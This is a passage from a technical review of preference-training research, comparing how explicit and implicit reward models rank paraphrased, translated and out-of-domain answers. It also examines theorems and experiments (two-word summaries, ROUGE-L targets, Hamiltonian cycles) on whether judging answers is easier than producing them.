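These are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference. The representations already contained the information the explicit models needed before any reward training. The max-margin separator for the original answers also ranked every pair of paraphrases correctly in the instruction-tuned models, and about 97% of pairs in the others.

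An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned a rule that favoured the wrong answers. The choice of phrases may have contributed. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", and so do two of the four disagreeing answers in the training data. An implicit model that learned to make "My" unlikely as a first word would penalise the agreeing paraphrases before it reached the word that expresses agreement.

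That would still be judging by surface wording, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how implicit models handle paraphrases in general. There were only two paraphrases on each side, and the task didn't require the models to learn more than a few fixed phrases.

### Chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues then ran experiments on realistic data, using six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers, and another on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. Both kinds of reward model fitted more than 99% of their training pairs.

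To change the wording without changing the content, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 paraphrases by hand, and 39 kept the original meaning. Two more test sets came from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over the six language models and three training runs of each.

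| Test set | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on math | Implicit, trained on math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
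| RewardBench math | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit model won all 18 comparisons on the original answers and all 18 on the paraphrases. Its lead was narrower in translation, but it still won most comparisons.

The sizes of the drops support the account less well. If implicit models depend more on wording, new wording should hurt them more. Paraphrasing lowered scores by almost the same amount for both, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Translation into French lowered the explicit models' scores by 10.7 points and the implicit models' by only 3.0.

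Implicit models started with lower accuracy, so it may be fairer to compare only the accuracy above 50%. On that measure, paraphrasing removed about a quarter of the explicit models' accuracy and nearly half of the implicit models'. But switching to French still removed more from the explicit models, 42% compared with 21%.

Most of the gap was therefore present before anyone changed the wording. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test answers already differ in wording from the training answers, though they are similar in meaning. This is plausible, especially with only 2,000 training pairs. But it makes the chat results weaker evidence for their account, because any other reason for explicit models to generalise better would produce the same gap on ordinary test data.

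Both kinds of model were about 97% accurate on held-out RewardMATH problems. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, the explicit models reached 98.8% while the implicit ones fell to 51.5%. Implicit models trained only on chat got 73.7% on the same problems, so training on mathematics seems to have taught the implicit models cues that were useless outside RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues classify the shift between benchmarks as a change of wording within one subject. But the benchmarks may differ in other ways, such as how their creators chose the incorrect solutions, so this test is less controlled than the one with paraphrases.

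### When the subject changes

Implicit models did as well as explicit models or better when tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on. After training on chat, they averaged 72.0% on the mathematics and code tests, compared with 62.1% for explicit models. Implicit models were also better at judging code after training on mathematics. The mathematics-trained models' results on chat are little help in comparing the two kinds, because neither did better than guessing.

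This partly fits the account. An explicit model's advantage should come from recognising familiar content in new words, so there is no reason to expect one when the content is also new. But that predicts a tie, and the implicit models were ahead by more than 20 points on RewardBench mathematics. Razin and colleagues do not explain this lead, and say that other factors probably also affect generalisation.

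Their result may also be specific to mathematics and code. When Lin and colleagues moved from Reddit posts to news articles, the subject changed too, and the explicit reward model kept its advantage.

### Where the score comes from

Explicit and implicit reward models differ in more than their sensitivity to individual tokens, so Razin and colleagues tested two other explanations on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One was that the representations of unfinished text, which normally affect only the implicit model's score, are misleading. To test this, they built an explicit model that averages the representations from every position in the answer, and it behaved much like an ordinary explicit model. The other was the implicit model's use of a reference policy. They removed it, and the implicit model still did worse than the explicit models when the wording changed.

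A third kind of reward model supports their account more strongly. The language model receives a question, an answer, and a prompt asking whether the answer is correct, and its probability of replying "Yes" is the reward. This model has no added linear layer and, like an implicit reward model, gets its score from next-token probabilities, but it computes them after the network has read the whole answer.

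| Trained on | Test | Explicit | Asked for "Yes" | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | RewardBench math | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |

The model that answers "Yes" or "No" behaved much more like an explicit reward model than an implicit one, so the linear layer is not essential. The important difference seems to be whether the score depends on a representation of the answer or on the probabilities of the answer's own words. The comparison is imperfect because this model was also trained with a different loss, which treats each answer as right or wrong instead of comparing two answers.

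Zhang and colleagues argued that the policy readily memorises random labels because its output layer is much larger. The model that answers "Yes" uses the same large layer and still generalises well. However, it depends mostly on two rows of that layer, while an implicit model uses a row for every word in the answer.

### From better rankings to better policies

If Razin and colleagues are right, two-stage training has an advantage because of where its score comes from, and would have it even if people's preferences were no simpler than the policy that satisfies them. This is compatible with the data processing inequality because the starting network already contained the knowledge that "certainly" means "yes", and an explicit reward model uses that knowledge better than direct fitting does.

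Their analysis also suggests how the policy's own samples could help. Direct fitting mainly adjusts the probabilities of words that appear in the preference data. A reward model can recognise the same qualities in the different words that the policy tends to use, and label those samples. Training on the new pairs adjusts the probabilities of those words too. On this reading, on-policy samples help by applying the existing information about people's preferences to the wording the policy produces.

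This account fits some of the earlier results. Online DPO had a smaller lead in Swamy and colleagues' experiment with narrow data, where direct fitting was already training on the policy's own wording and a reward model had less to add. The account less easily explains why online DPO still improved the DPO policy so much there, unless the first round of training had changed the policy's wording substantially.

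This account is an inference, because Razin and colleagues measured only how accurately reward models rank answers and did not train policies with them. They describe the link to two-stage training as a possible interpretation of their analysis. They also note that accuracy alone does not determine how useful a reward model is. For example, explicit models separated answers by wider margins, averaging 1.01 standard deviations of the reward on the chat test compared with 0.81 for implicit models. Other work suggests that wide margins help reinforcement learning. But margins cannot explain two-stage training's lead in the main experiment of Swamy and colleagues, which used only the order of the scores.

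Lin and colleagues did test how rankings affect the policies trained on them. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters by DPO, then ran two rounds of online DPO in which either an explicit reward model or DPO's own implicit one chose the pairs. They measured win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and corrected for answer length.

| Reward model | Starting model | DPO | Round one | Round two |
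|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The explicit reward model added 3.8 points to the DPO policy, and the implicit one added 1.0. This difference, the best-of-N results and the similar comparison by Zhang and colleagues make it likely that better rankings lead to better policies. They do not show why the rankings are better, since the simpler-verifier proposal predicts the same outcome.

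Changing the subject between the two stages would be more informative. If a developer fitted both kinds of reward model to chat comparisons and then used each to train a policy to write code, the results of Razin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward model might produce the better policy. The simpler-verifier proposal gives no obvious reason to expect that reversal.

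## Does the advantage vanish when judging is as hard as producing?

If two-stage training wins because judging is simpler to learn than producing, its advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is just as hard. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks from the same Reddit posts, and online DPO lost all or nearly all of its advantage on both. This result supports their proposal, because the test could have gone against it. However, both tasks also differ from ordinary summarisation in other ways that could have removed the advantage.

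### Small reward models choose as well as large ones

The prediction matters only if judging ordinary summaries is simpler than writing them. To check this, Swamy and colleagues trained explicit reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used each one to choose the best of up to 25 summaries from a supervised policy with either 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters. For the larger policy, a much smaller reward model chose about as well as one of the policy's own size. For the smaller policy, a much larger reward model brought no visible benefit. Using a larger policy, however, raised the win rate. They conclude that approximating the reward takes a smaller network than approximating the policy.

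With only 600 test posts, this experiment could miss a difference of a few points. More seriously, equal performance may reflect a shortage of data. A large reward model can beat a small one only if it learns something from the comparisons that the small one cannot. Perhaps 92,900 noisy comparisons are enough for both to learn to prefer summaries that mention the main events, but not enough for either to learn the finer points of people's taste.

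The reward models seem to have left a lot unlearned. At 2.8B, the explicit reward model scored 0.610 on held-out comparisons. If that figure is an accuracy, it is well below the 77% rate at which the original labellers agreed with the researchers.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found a similar pattern in school mathematics. They trained verifiers to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer, then had each verifier pick from 100 solutions. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly. If so, the verifier learns a simple rule, though the real standard of correctness may be more complex.

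The same study also provides some evidence against the data-shortage explanation. Verifiers with 175 billion parameters needed fewer training problems than verifiers with 6 billion to beat ordinary fine-tuning, although they also had a stronger generator. If larger reward models also learn faster from human preferences, the 6.9B model should have had an advantage even with limited data. Training each size on increasing amounts of data would help settle this. If the reward is simple, all sizes should level off together, but if data are the limit, the larger models should outperform the smaller ones as comparisons accumulate.

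The benefit of a larger policy is weak evidence about how complicated a change preference training has to make. Before any preference training, the 2.8B policy already won 30.5% of comparisons and the 1.4B policy 26.2%, a difference that comes from earlier training. Shi and colleagues still take the benefit as support for their view that a policy needs a larger network, because its token scores must reflect every continuation. They also mention an earlier system that paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

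Simpler targets do not always lead to better generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues also compared a verifier that judged only finished solutions with one that predicted success after every token, a harder and noisier target. The token-by-token verifier learned more slowly but ended up better, while the one that judged only finished solutions soon began to overfit.

### Two-word summaries

A shorter answer is simpler to produce because each token has fewer possible continuations. Two-word summaries are close to the one-token case, where the proposal predicts no advantage.

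Swamy and colleagues cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5 and changed the prompt to ask for a two-word summary. They had no human preferences for such summaries, so GPT-4o wrote two for each training post and chose the better one. GPT-4o also wrote the reference summaries for the test and judged the policies against them on 6,000 posts. Online DPO started from the DPO policy. The table shows the 1.4B model's win rates, in percent, for this experiment and the main one.

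| Policy | Two-word summaries | Ordinary summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.3 | 26.2 |
| DPO | 21.9 | 49.7 |
| Online DPO from the DPO policy | 23.2 | 59.3 |
| Gain from online DPO | 1.3 | 9.6 |

Sampling error does not explain the contrast. The two-word win rates for DPO and online DPO each have a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.8 points if the errors are independent. The true gain could be anywhere from zero to nearly three points, but it is probably not close to 9.6.

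Low win rates compress differences, but not by enough to explain the two-word result. On ordinary summaries, online DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 1.47. The same improvement in the odds would have raised the two-word win rate from 21.9% to 29.3%. Alternatively, a 1.4B model may be unable to find the two words GPT-4o would choose, however good the feedback. The experiment did not include a second pass of DPO, which would have shown whether further training of any kind could help.

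A more mundane possibility is that online DPO had too little to learn from. It trains on the best and worst of 25 samples, and if all 25 are identical, so are the best and worst, and the DPO loss has no gradient. This is much more likely with short answers. If the policy chose between two tokens at each step, one 1,024 times as likely as the other at the low sampling temperature used here, all 25 samples would be identical 95% of the time for two-token summaries, but only 27% of the time for 53-token ones.

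Real text is less regular than this, but the two-word run may well have had far fewer useful pairs. Swamy and colleagues do not report how many distinct summaries the policy wrote or how accurately the reward model ranked them. Using GPT-4o as the labeller is a less likely cause, because online DPO improved the DPO policy by 8.4 points when GPT-4o labelled full-length summaries.

### Overlap with a hidden summary

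The other test makes judging harder. ROUGE-L is an automatic score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both a summary and a reference. Swamy and colleagues used the F1 version, which doubles the length of that sequence and divides by the total number of words in the two texts. For example, the longest sequence shared by the openings "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach" and "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago" is "going on date", so the score is 2 × 3 / (11 + 13), or 0.25.

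Swamy and colleagues argue that because the reward model never sees the reference, it would need a table of all the references to judge perfectly, and that such a table would make producing as easy as judging.

For each training post, the supervised 1.4B policy wrote 25 summaries. The ones with the highest and lowest overlap with the human-preferred summary became the preference pair. After training, the policies had these average scores on new posts:

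| Training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| DPO, one pass | 0.354 |
| Online DPO from the DPO policy | 0.352 |
| DPO, two passes | 0.358 |

Swamy and colleagues infer from the second pass that DPO had not yet reached its best performance, so online DPO had room to improve. But the differences are tiny, and the paper does not give the number of test posts for this metric. If scores vary between posts with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average is 0.006 over 600 posts and 0.002 over 6,000. Testing every policy on the same posts would cancel some of that error, but the gain from the second pass might still be noise.

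A larger problem with the argument about the table is that a table of the training references is useless for a new post. For such a post, any judge can only estimate how much a summary is likely to overlap with what a person would write. That estimate might rest on simple features, such as length and common phrases, or there might be almost nothing to learn.

The supervised policy's own ROUGE-L score would help distinguish these cases, but the paper does not report it. If that score was already about 0.35, DPO had learned almost nothing either, and the experiment shows only that no method can meet a standard it cannot predict. The proposal does, in one sense, predict that a reward model will fail on a hard reward, but every account of two-stage training predicts that a bad reward model will be useless, so this outcome would not favour the proposal over its rivals.

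Ordinary DPO also had better data than in the main experiment. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of 25 samples from the supervised policy, with exact labels. Online DPO added samples from the newer policy, but their labels were only the reward model's predictions.

Shi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy. They prove that online DPO may then do no better than ordinary DPO. But their theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, which seems unlikely when the reward depends on a hidden text. Their version of online DPO also uses labels from true preferences instead of a reward model.

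An easy control experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A program can compute ROUGE-L exactly, so it could replace the reward model in labeling the DPO policy's new samples. If exact labels raised the score, the reward model's errors would explain the original result. Otherwise, the cause would more likely lie in the policy or the training procedure.

### Smaller preference datasets

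The preprint contains another test, which the ICLR version omits. Swamy and colleagues trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons. Online DPO, starting from the supervised policy, stayed 10 to 12 points ahead throughout.

This does not match the main experiment, where the same comparison gave online DPO a lead of 6.4 points at 1.4B and 5.9 at 2.8B. The preprint does not explain the difference. The main experiment has a 9.6-point gap, but it is for online DPO that starts from the DPO policy. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the steadiness of the lead is more informative than its size.

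We would expect a steady lead if training a reward model first made every comparison more informative by a fixed factor. Suppose each doubling of the data adds 5.5 points to both methods' win rates. A constant lead of 11 points would then mean that direct fitting needs four times as many comparisons to reach the same win rate. A steady lead would fit the simpler-verifier proposal, but also any other account in which explicit reward models learn more from the same data, including Razin and colleagues' account.

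The advantage must disappear when there are no comparisons, since both methods then leave the supervised policy unchanged. It may also disappear when there are very few. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers brought no benefit with small training sets, and suspected that the verifiers overfitted to the correct answers before learning to recognize good reasoning. But their baseline was supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

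### The conflict over one-token answers

The two accounts conflict most directly over one-token answers. The simpler-verifier proposal predicts no advantage there, but under Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues, explicit reward models can have a large advantage in ranking unseen words.

Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about which weights tokens share. In the theorem, the policy has a separate row of weights for every token, and the network underneath stays fixed. Shi and colleagues found that both routes need the same amount of data in a case where the policy instead applies a single list of weights to features of the whole answer.

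This matters in the earlier example, where people preferred "yes" to "no". A policy with a single list of weights on the same features as the explicit reward model would also learn to favour "certainly" over "nope", but the policy with separate rows did not. Real language models are probably between these two cases, because developers train the whole network.

For one-token answers, judging and producing are therefore equally complex as functions, but not necessarily equally complex for a network to learn. Supporters of the proposal could define complexity relative to the network, so that a reward that depends on one short list of weights counts as simpler than a policy with a row for each of 50,000 tokens. This would reconcile the proposal with Theorem 2, but the proposal would no longer predict that short answers remove the advantage.

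The two-word experiment does not contradict the theorem either, because the theorem concerns answers that never appeared in training. The 92,900 pairs of two-word summaries contain about 370,000 words, so most of the words the policy needed had probably appeared in training. The theorem is also about ranking, and better rankings of unseen words can improve a policy only if the policy sometimes generates those words. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may contribute to the difference between policies, but they reject it as an explanation for the difference in ranking accuracy.

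Factual questions also give reason to doubt that short answers are always as easy to produce as to judge. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. They asked the models either to supply the answer or to say whether a proposed answer was correct. The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could supply them. At some points in training, they verified answers at well above chance but supplied almost no correct ones. More exposure to the facts usually closed the gap, though it persisted throughout in one of the smaller models.

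This is weaker evidence against the proposal than it appears, because producing an answer is a stricter test than checking one. A model that scores the right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time can do well at telling a right answer from a wrong one. But among 1,000 candidates, about 100 wrong answers would score higher than the right one, so the model would rarely produce it. The same scores could therefore lead to good verification and poor generation, even if neither function is simpler. The experiment also involved no preference training, so it does not show that a reward model would have helped.

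A better test would vary the length of the answers separately from whether their words appear in the preference data. Researchers could choose a task where many different words are equally good answers, then leave some of those words out of the comparisons. For longer answers, they could make the value of each word depend on the others, so that producing a good answer requires planning. The two accounts predict different advantages for two-stage training:

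| Answers | Good words in the comparisons | Simpler-verifier proposal | Surface-wording account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | All | None | Small |
| One token | Only some | None | Large |
| Long | All | Large | Small |
| Long | Only some | Large | Large |

With one-token answers, the researchers could also avoid the problem of identical samples by scoring every candidate word with the reward model and calculating the soft-optimal policy exactly. They would need to measure both ranking accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. If the explicit reward model ranked the missing words better but the policy did not improve, Theorem 2 could be right about reward models without explaining why two-stage training wins.

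## Must a model learn to produce good answers in order to judge them?

Swamy and colleagues argue that implicit reward models rank answers less accurately than explicit ones because they must learn "a fundamentally more complex object (equivalent to a generator)" to fit the preference data. Razin and colleagues prove that a model need not learn to generate correct answers in order to rank them, since a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never write a correct one.

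### A perfect judge that is nearly always wrong

Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues covers tasks, such as mathematics problems, where every answer is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if, for every prompt, it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Any margin above zero gives perfect ranking accuracy. According to the theorem, an implicit reward model can be a verifier with margin δ even if its policy is at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as the reference policy to answer correctly.

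The proof constructs such a policy. It multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one:

```
π(y | x) = ref(y | x) · exp(δ/β) / Z(x)     if y is correct
π(y | x) = ref(y | x) / Z(x)                if y is incorrect

Z(x) = 1 + p · ( exp(δ/β) − 1 )
```

Here p is the reference policy's total probability of a correct answer. The implicit reward is β · log(π/ref), so correct answers get δ − β · log Z(x) and incorrect ones get −β · log Z(x), a difference of δ. The new policy answers correctly with probability p · exp(δ/β) / Z(x), which is at most p · exp(δ/β) because Z(x) is at least 1.

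Suppose the reference policy answers correctly one time in a million, and exp(δ/β) is 100. Z(x) is then 1.000099, and the new policy answers correctly just under one time in 10,000, even though it never makes a mistake as a judge.

This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability, and a rare answer can become much more probable while remaining rare. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar correction for rarity when they compare what language models write with what the models judge to be valid. Models often give valid strings a low likelihood because those strings are rare, so raw likelihood is a poor guide to validity.

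Corollary 1 extends the theorem to tasks that get harder as the prompt gets longer. Razin and colleagues call a policy an efficient generator if its chance of a correct answer shrinks no faster than some fixed inverse power of the prompt's length, such as 1/n³ for a prompt of n tokens. In that example, drawing a few times n³ samples would very probably produce a correct answer. If the reference policy is not an efficient generator, an implicit reward model can be a verifier with any fixed margin even though its own policy is not an efficient generator either.

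An efficient generator is still efficient if its success rate is divided by a constant, so if the new policy were efficient, the reference policy would have been too. For example, if the reference policy's chance of success halves with every extra token, it is about 10⁻¹⁵ at 50 tokens, and multiplying it by 100 raises it only to about 10⁻¹³.

### Confident judging does require better generation

The factor exp(δ/β) is constant but can be very large. The table applies the construction to a reference policy that is right one time in a million, with β = 0.05, the value used in Swamy and colleagues' main experiment. The second column shows the implied probability that a correct answer beats an incorrect one.

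| Margin δ | Implied preference for the correct answer | Factor exp(δ/β) | Chance of writing a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 0.23 | 56% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.46 | 61% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.69 | 67% | 1 million | 50% |
| 0.92 | 72% | 100 million | 99% |

Ranking accuracy is perfect in every row except the first. But when the policy gives correct answers a 67% chance of winning, it already writes them half the time.

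No policy with the same margin could be a worse generator than this one. Razin and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their definition. Let m be the largest factor by which training has multiplied the probability of any incorrect answer. Training must then have multiplied the probability of every correct answer by at least m · exp(δ/β). Summing over all answers shows that the odds of a correct answer must be at least exp(δ/β) times the reference policy's odds. The construction gives exactly this minimum.

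Swamy and colleagues' claim is therefore partly right. A policy that confidently separates all correct answers from all incorrect ones must also be much better than the reference policy at producing correct answers. But accurate ranking needs only a tiny margin. Preference data also contain very few of the possible answers, so a policy can separate those by a wide margin while treating other strings quite differently.

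### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether a network would learn to judge answers without learning to produce them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges of a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete.

The researchers built each graph by connecting ten vertices in a random cycle, then adding each remaining possible edge with a probability of 0.2. The prompt listed the vertices and edges. The preferred answer was an ordering of the vertices that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected answer was an ordering that did not. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B, making 15 passes through 1,000 pairs, and tested them on another 200. They also sampled one answer from the implicit model's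 policy for each training and test graph.

| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Test accuracy | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles written | Cannot write text | 0 |

These are averages over three runs. The implicit model's lead is two or three test pairs, so the two models judged about equally well. Changing the learning rate, β, the number of vertices or the density of edges gave similar results. The policies failed even on the training graphs, although a correct cycle for each graph had appeared 15 times in training as the preferred answer.

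This is strong evidence against the idea that implicit reward models rank badly because they must also learn to generate answers. The result fits the surface-wording account better, since the test answers use the same ten vertex labels as the training answers.

However, the task was easier than its NP-completeness suggests. A graph built this way has about 17 of the 45 possible edges. If the rejected orderings were random, about six of their ten steps would use missing edges. A judge that checked only four of the ten steps would then rank about 99% of the pairs correctly.

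Finding a cycle in such a small graph is not very hard either. By a rough calculation, a walk that always moved to a random unvisited neighbour would complete a Hamiltonian cycle in at least 1% of attempts. That would give about 40 correct cycles over three runs with 1,200 graphs each. The trained policies produced none, so they had apparently learned to check edges without using them to choose the next vertex.

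The policies may also have produced no correct cycles partly because they failed to follow the answer format. Both answers in every training pair were valid orderings of the ten vertices, so the comparisons never taught the policies to prefer valid orderings to other text. Razin and colleagues report how many samples were correct cycles, but not how many were valid orderings.

### Existence and learnability

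Theorem 1 shows that a suitable probability distribution exists, but not that a network that generates one token at a time can learn it from a few comparisons. The rest of this subsection is reasoning from the construction, not a published result.

Let k be exp(δ/β), and let c(s) be the reference policy's chance of finishing correctly after the partial answer s. The constructed policy's probability for the next token a is

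```
π(a | s) = ref(a | s) · [ 1 + (k − 1) · c(s, a) ] / [ 1 + (k − 1) · c(s) ]
```

where c(s, a) is the chance of finishing correctly after adding a. Computing these probabilities exactly means looking ahead over all continuations, as with soft Q-values. For Hamiltonian cycles, even deciding whether c(s, a) is above zero is NP-complete, because it means deciding whether a partial route can still become a full cycle. Swamy and colleagues could therefore accept the theorem and still argue that the constructed policy is hard to learn.

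But when correct answers are rare, the early probabilities hardly need to change. Suppose the answer is a six-digit number, only one number is correct, and the reference policy chooses every digit at random. With k at 100, the constructed policy writes each correct digit with the following probability, provided the earlier digits are correct:

| Digit | Reference policy | Constructed policy |
|---|---|---|
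| 1 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 10% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 54.8% |
| 6 | 10% | 91.7% |

The last three digits account for a factor of 91 out of the total 100. A network could leave the first three almost unchanged and look ahead only near the end, when few continuations remain.

A network might not need to look ahead to judge the pairs in the Hamiltonian experiment. The first nine vertices of an ordering determine the tenth, so after those nine the network can check the edges and make the tenth vertex less likely if any edge is missing. If the score includes the marker that ends the text, the network could also adjust that marker's probability based on the whole answer. Either way, it would still choose the first nine vertices as the reference policy does, so it would be little better at finding cycles.

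Such a policy would not be a verifier in the sense of Theorem 1. The probability it took away from wrong orderings would go to other wrong strings, raising their implicit rewards. The training pairs would not penalise this, because they contain only valid orderings.

Researchers could check whether the trained models use this shortcut by measuring where the scores of correct and incorrect orderings separate, which is easy because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If the gap appears mostly at the end, the network is scoring answers once they are complete. A gap that grows steadily would mean the network scores each edge as it comes, which should also make it better at choosing the next vertex.

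Direct fitting does not always leave a model this weak at generation. In Swamy and colleagues' main experiment, DPO clearly improved the policy's summaries, but the starting model could already write acceptable ones. Corollary 1 matters most for tasks where the reference policy almost never succeeds, unlike summarisation.

### How the two groups answer each other

Razin and colleagues apply Theorem 1 only to the ranking of answers, and accept that a generation-verification gap may still affect the final policies.

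Swamy and colleagues do not discuss Theorem 1 in the version of their paper submitted to ICLR, and they still claim that implicit reward models must learn the equivalent of a generator. They do respond to a different paper by Razin and others, which showed that reinforcement learning can stall when a reward model gives a policy's samples very similar scores. They rule this out because their training used only the order of the scores.

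The Hamiltonian policies ranked nearly all the test pairs correctly without learning to write a single cycle, so fitting the comparisons does not require the soft Q-values for the true reward. The closest thing to a counterargument is Swamy and colleagues' earlier point that DPO fits soft Q-values and so must learn the generator, which would follow if fitting the comparisons did require those values.

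The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Razin and colleagues are right that a policy can judge answers accurately without being able to produce good ones. But Swamy and colleagues mainly want to explain the quality of the final policy, and the same experiment gives them some support, because direct fitting produced a policy that was excellent at judging answers but useless at generating them. That leaves room for a second stage to do better.

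### When reinforcement learning could do better

Reinforcement learning might turn the ability to recognise a cycle into the ability to write one, but Razin and colleagues did not try this. Their implicit reward model ranked orderings as well as the explicit one, so either should be able to guide the training. If training worked equally well with both, the gain would come from optimising the policy on new samples rather than from more accurate ranking.

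A second stage might not help, even with a perfect reward model. The policy constructed for Theorem 1 is also the soft-optimal policy for a reward of δ for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning with that reward, the same reference policy and the same β would therefore have the same weak generator as its optimum. In the earlier example, that generator would still answer correctly only one time in 10,000.

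To do better, a developer could lower β, scale up the reward, or repeat the process with each new policy as the next reference. If every round multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 100, four rounds would raise the success rate from one in a million to 0.01%, then 1%, 50% and 99%.

In practice, reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers that the policy actually writes. Suppose a developer draws 25 independent samples for each of 92,900 prompts, roughly as in Swamy and colleagues' experiment:

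| Chance that a sample is correct | Prompts with at least one correct sample |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 232 |
| 1 in 100 | About 20,600 |

Direct fitting could therefore be a useful first step, even if it only raises the success rate from one in a million to one in 10,000. But with 25 samples per prompt, nearly all prompts would still have no correct sample. If the reward only distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, all the samples for such a prompt get the same score, and the policy learns nothing from them.

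If the reward model gave partial credit, with higher scores for orderings with fewer missing edges, the policy could improve one edge at a time before it ever wrote a full cycle. A reward model trained on the Hamiltonian pairs might learn such a score, because counting missing edges is a good way to tell the two answers in each pair apart. But no training pair compares two incorrect orderings, so the reward model might instead rank them by some irrelevant feature and lead the policy away from a full cycle.

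*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) defines a model as having a generation-verification gap if, for some N, the answer it selects from N of its own samples is better on average than a single sample. In creative writing, Qwen3-8B had a larger gap than Qwen3-4B at every N tested, and using the model's own judgements as a reward improved its writing. By this measure, a perfect judge adds little when the generator is very weak. If one sample in a million is correct, choosing the best of 25 raises the success rate only to 0.0025%.

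The second stage can also fail because the judge is too weak. Davidson and colleagues cite work documenting cases where models seem better at generating answers than at verifying them.

A modified Hamiltonian experiment could test which of the two accounts explains why two-stage training wins. Researchers could first teach the policy to write valid orderings, so that it sometimes found a cycle by chance, and then compare direct fitting with two-stage training. The simpler-verifier proposal predicts a large advantage for two-stage training, because checking a cycle is easier than finding one. The surface-wording account predicts little or none, because all the answers use the same ten labels and the two kinds of reward model rank them equally well.

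## Does the pattern hold on other tasks and larger models?

Swamy and colleagues predict that the advantage of two-stage training grows on tasks that need more planning. Testing this directly would require fitting a reward model and a policy to the same preferences on tasks of several lengths, then checking whether the advantage grows with length. None of the experiments below does this. They compare learning to judge with learning to produce in mathematics, code and robotics, but the two usually use different data, and many of the rewards don't come from preferences.

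### Rewards from preferences and rewards from a checker

In mathematics and programming, a checker can often decide whether an answer is right, for example by comparing it with a reference answer or running the code. Each new sample then gets a correct label, which adds information that was not in the original data, so it is not puzzling when reinforcement learning does better.

Some studies fall in between, using a checker to label a limited number of answers and then training a verifier to predict the labels of other answers. Swamy and colleagues note that their argument also covers reward models learned from such right-or-wrong labels. The original puzzle would apply here too if direct fitting used the same labels, but in most of these studies direct fitting imitates example solutions instead.

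### Copying solutions or learning to grade them

Swamy and colleagues cite *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence for their proposal. The paper compares verifier-free and verifier-based training. In verifier-free training, the model is trained to imitate n correct solutions from an expert. In verifier-based training, it is trained on scores for n of the starting model's own solutions, without access to the expert.

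The model may write up to H tokens per problem. It earns one point for the token at which it reaches the right answer and one for every token it has left. If H is 10, reaching the answer at the fourth token earns 7 points.

The theorem has two main conditions:

- **Heterogeneity:** the starting model's solutions to a problem vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer.
- **Anti-concentration:** the starting model has at least a fixed probability, c, of writing a solution that scores well above its own average for the problem.

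Ignoring constants and logarithms, the points lost relative to a good expert are then

```
verifier-free training:    at least  H / √n   in the worst case
verifier-based training:   at most   H / (c · n)
```

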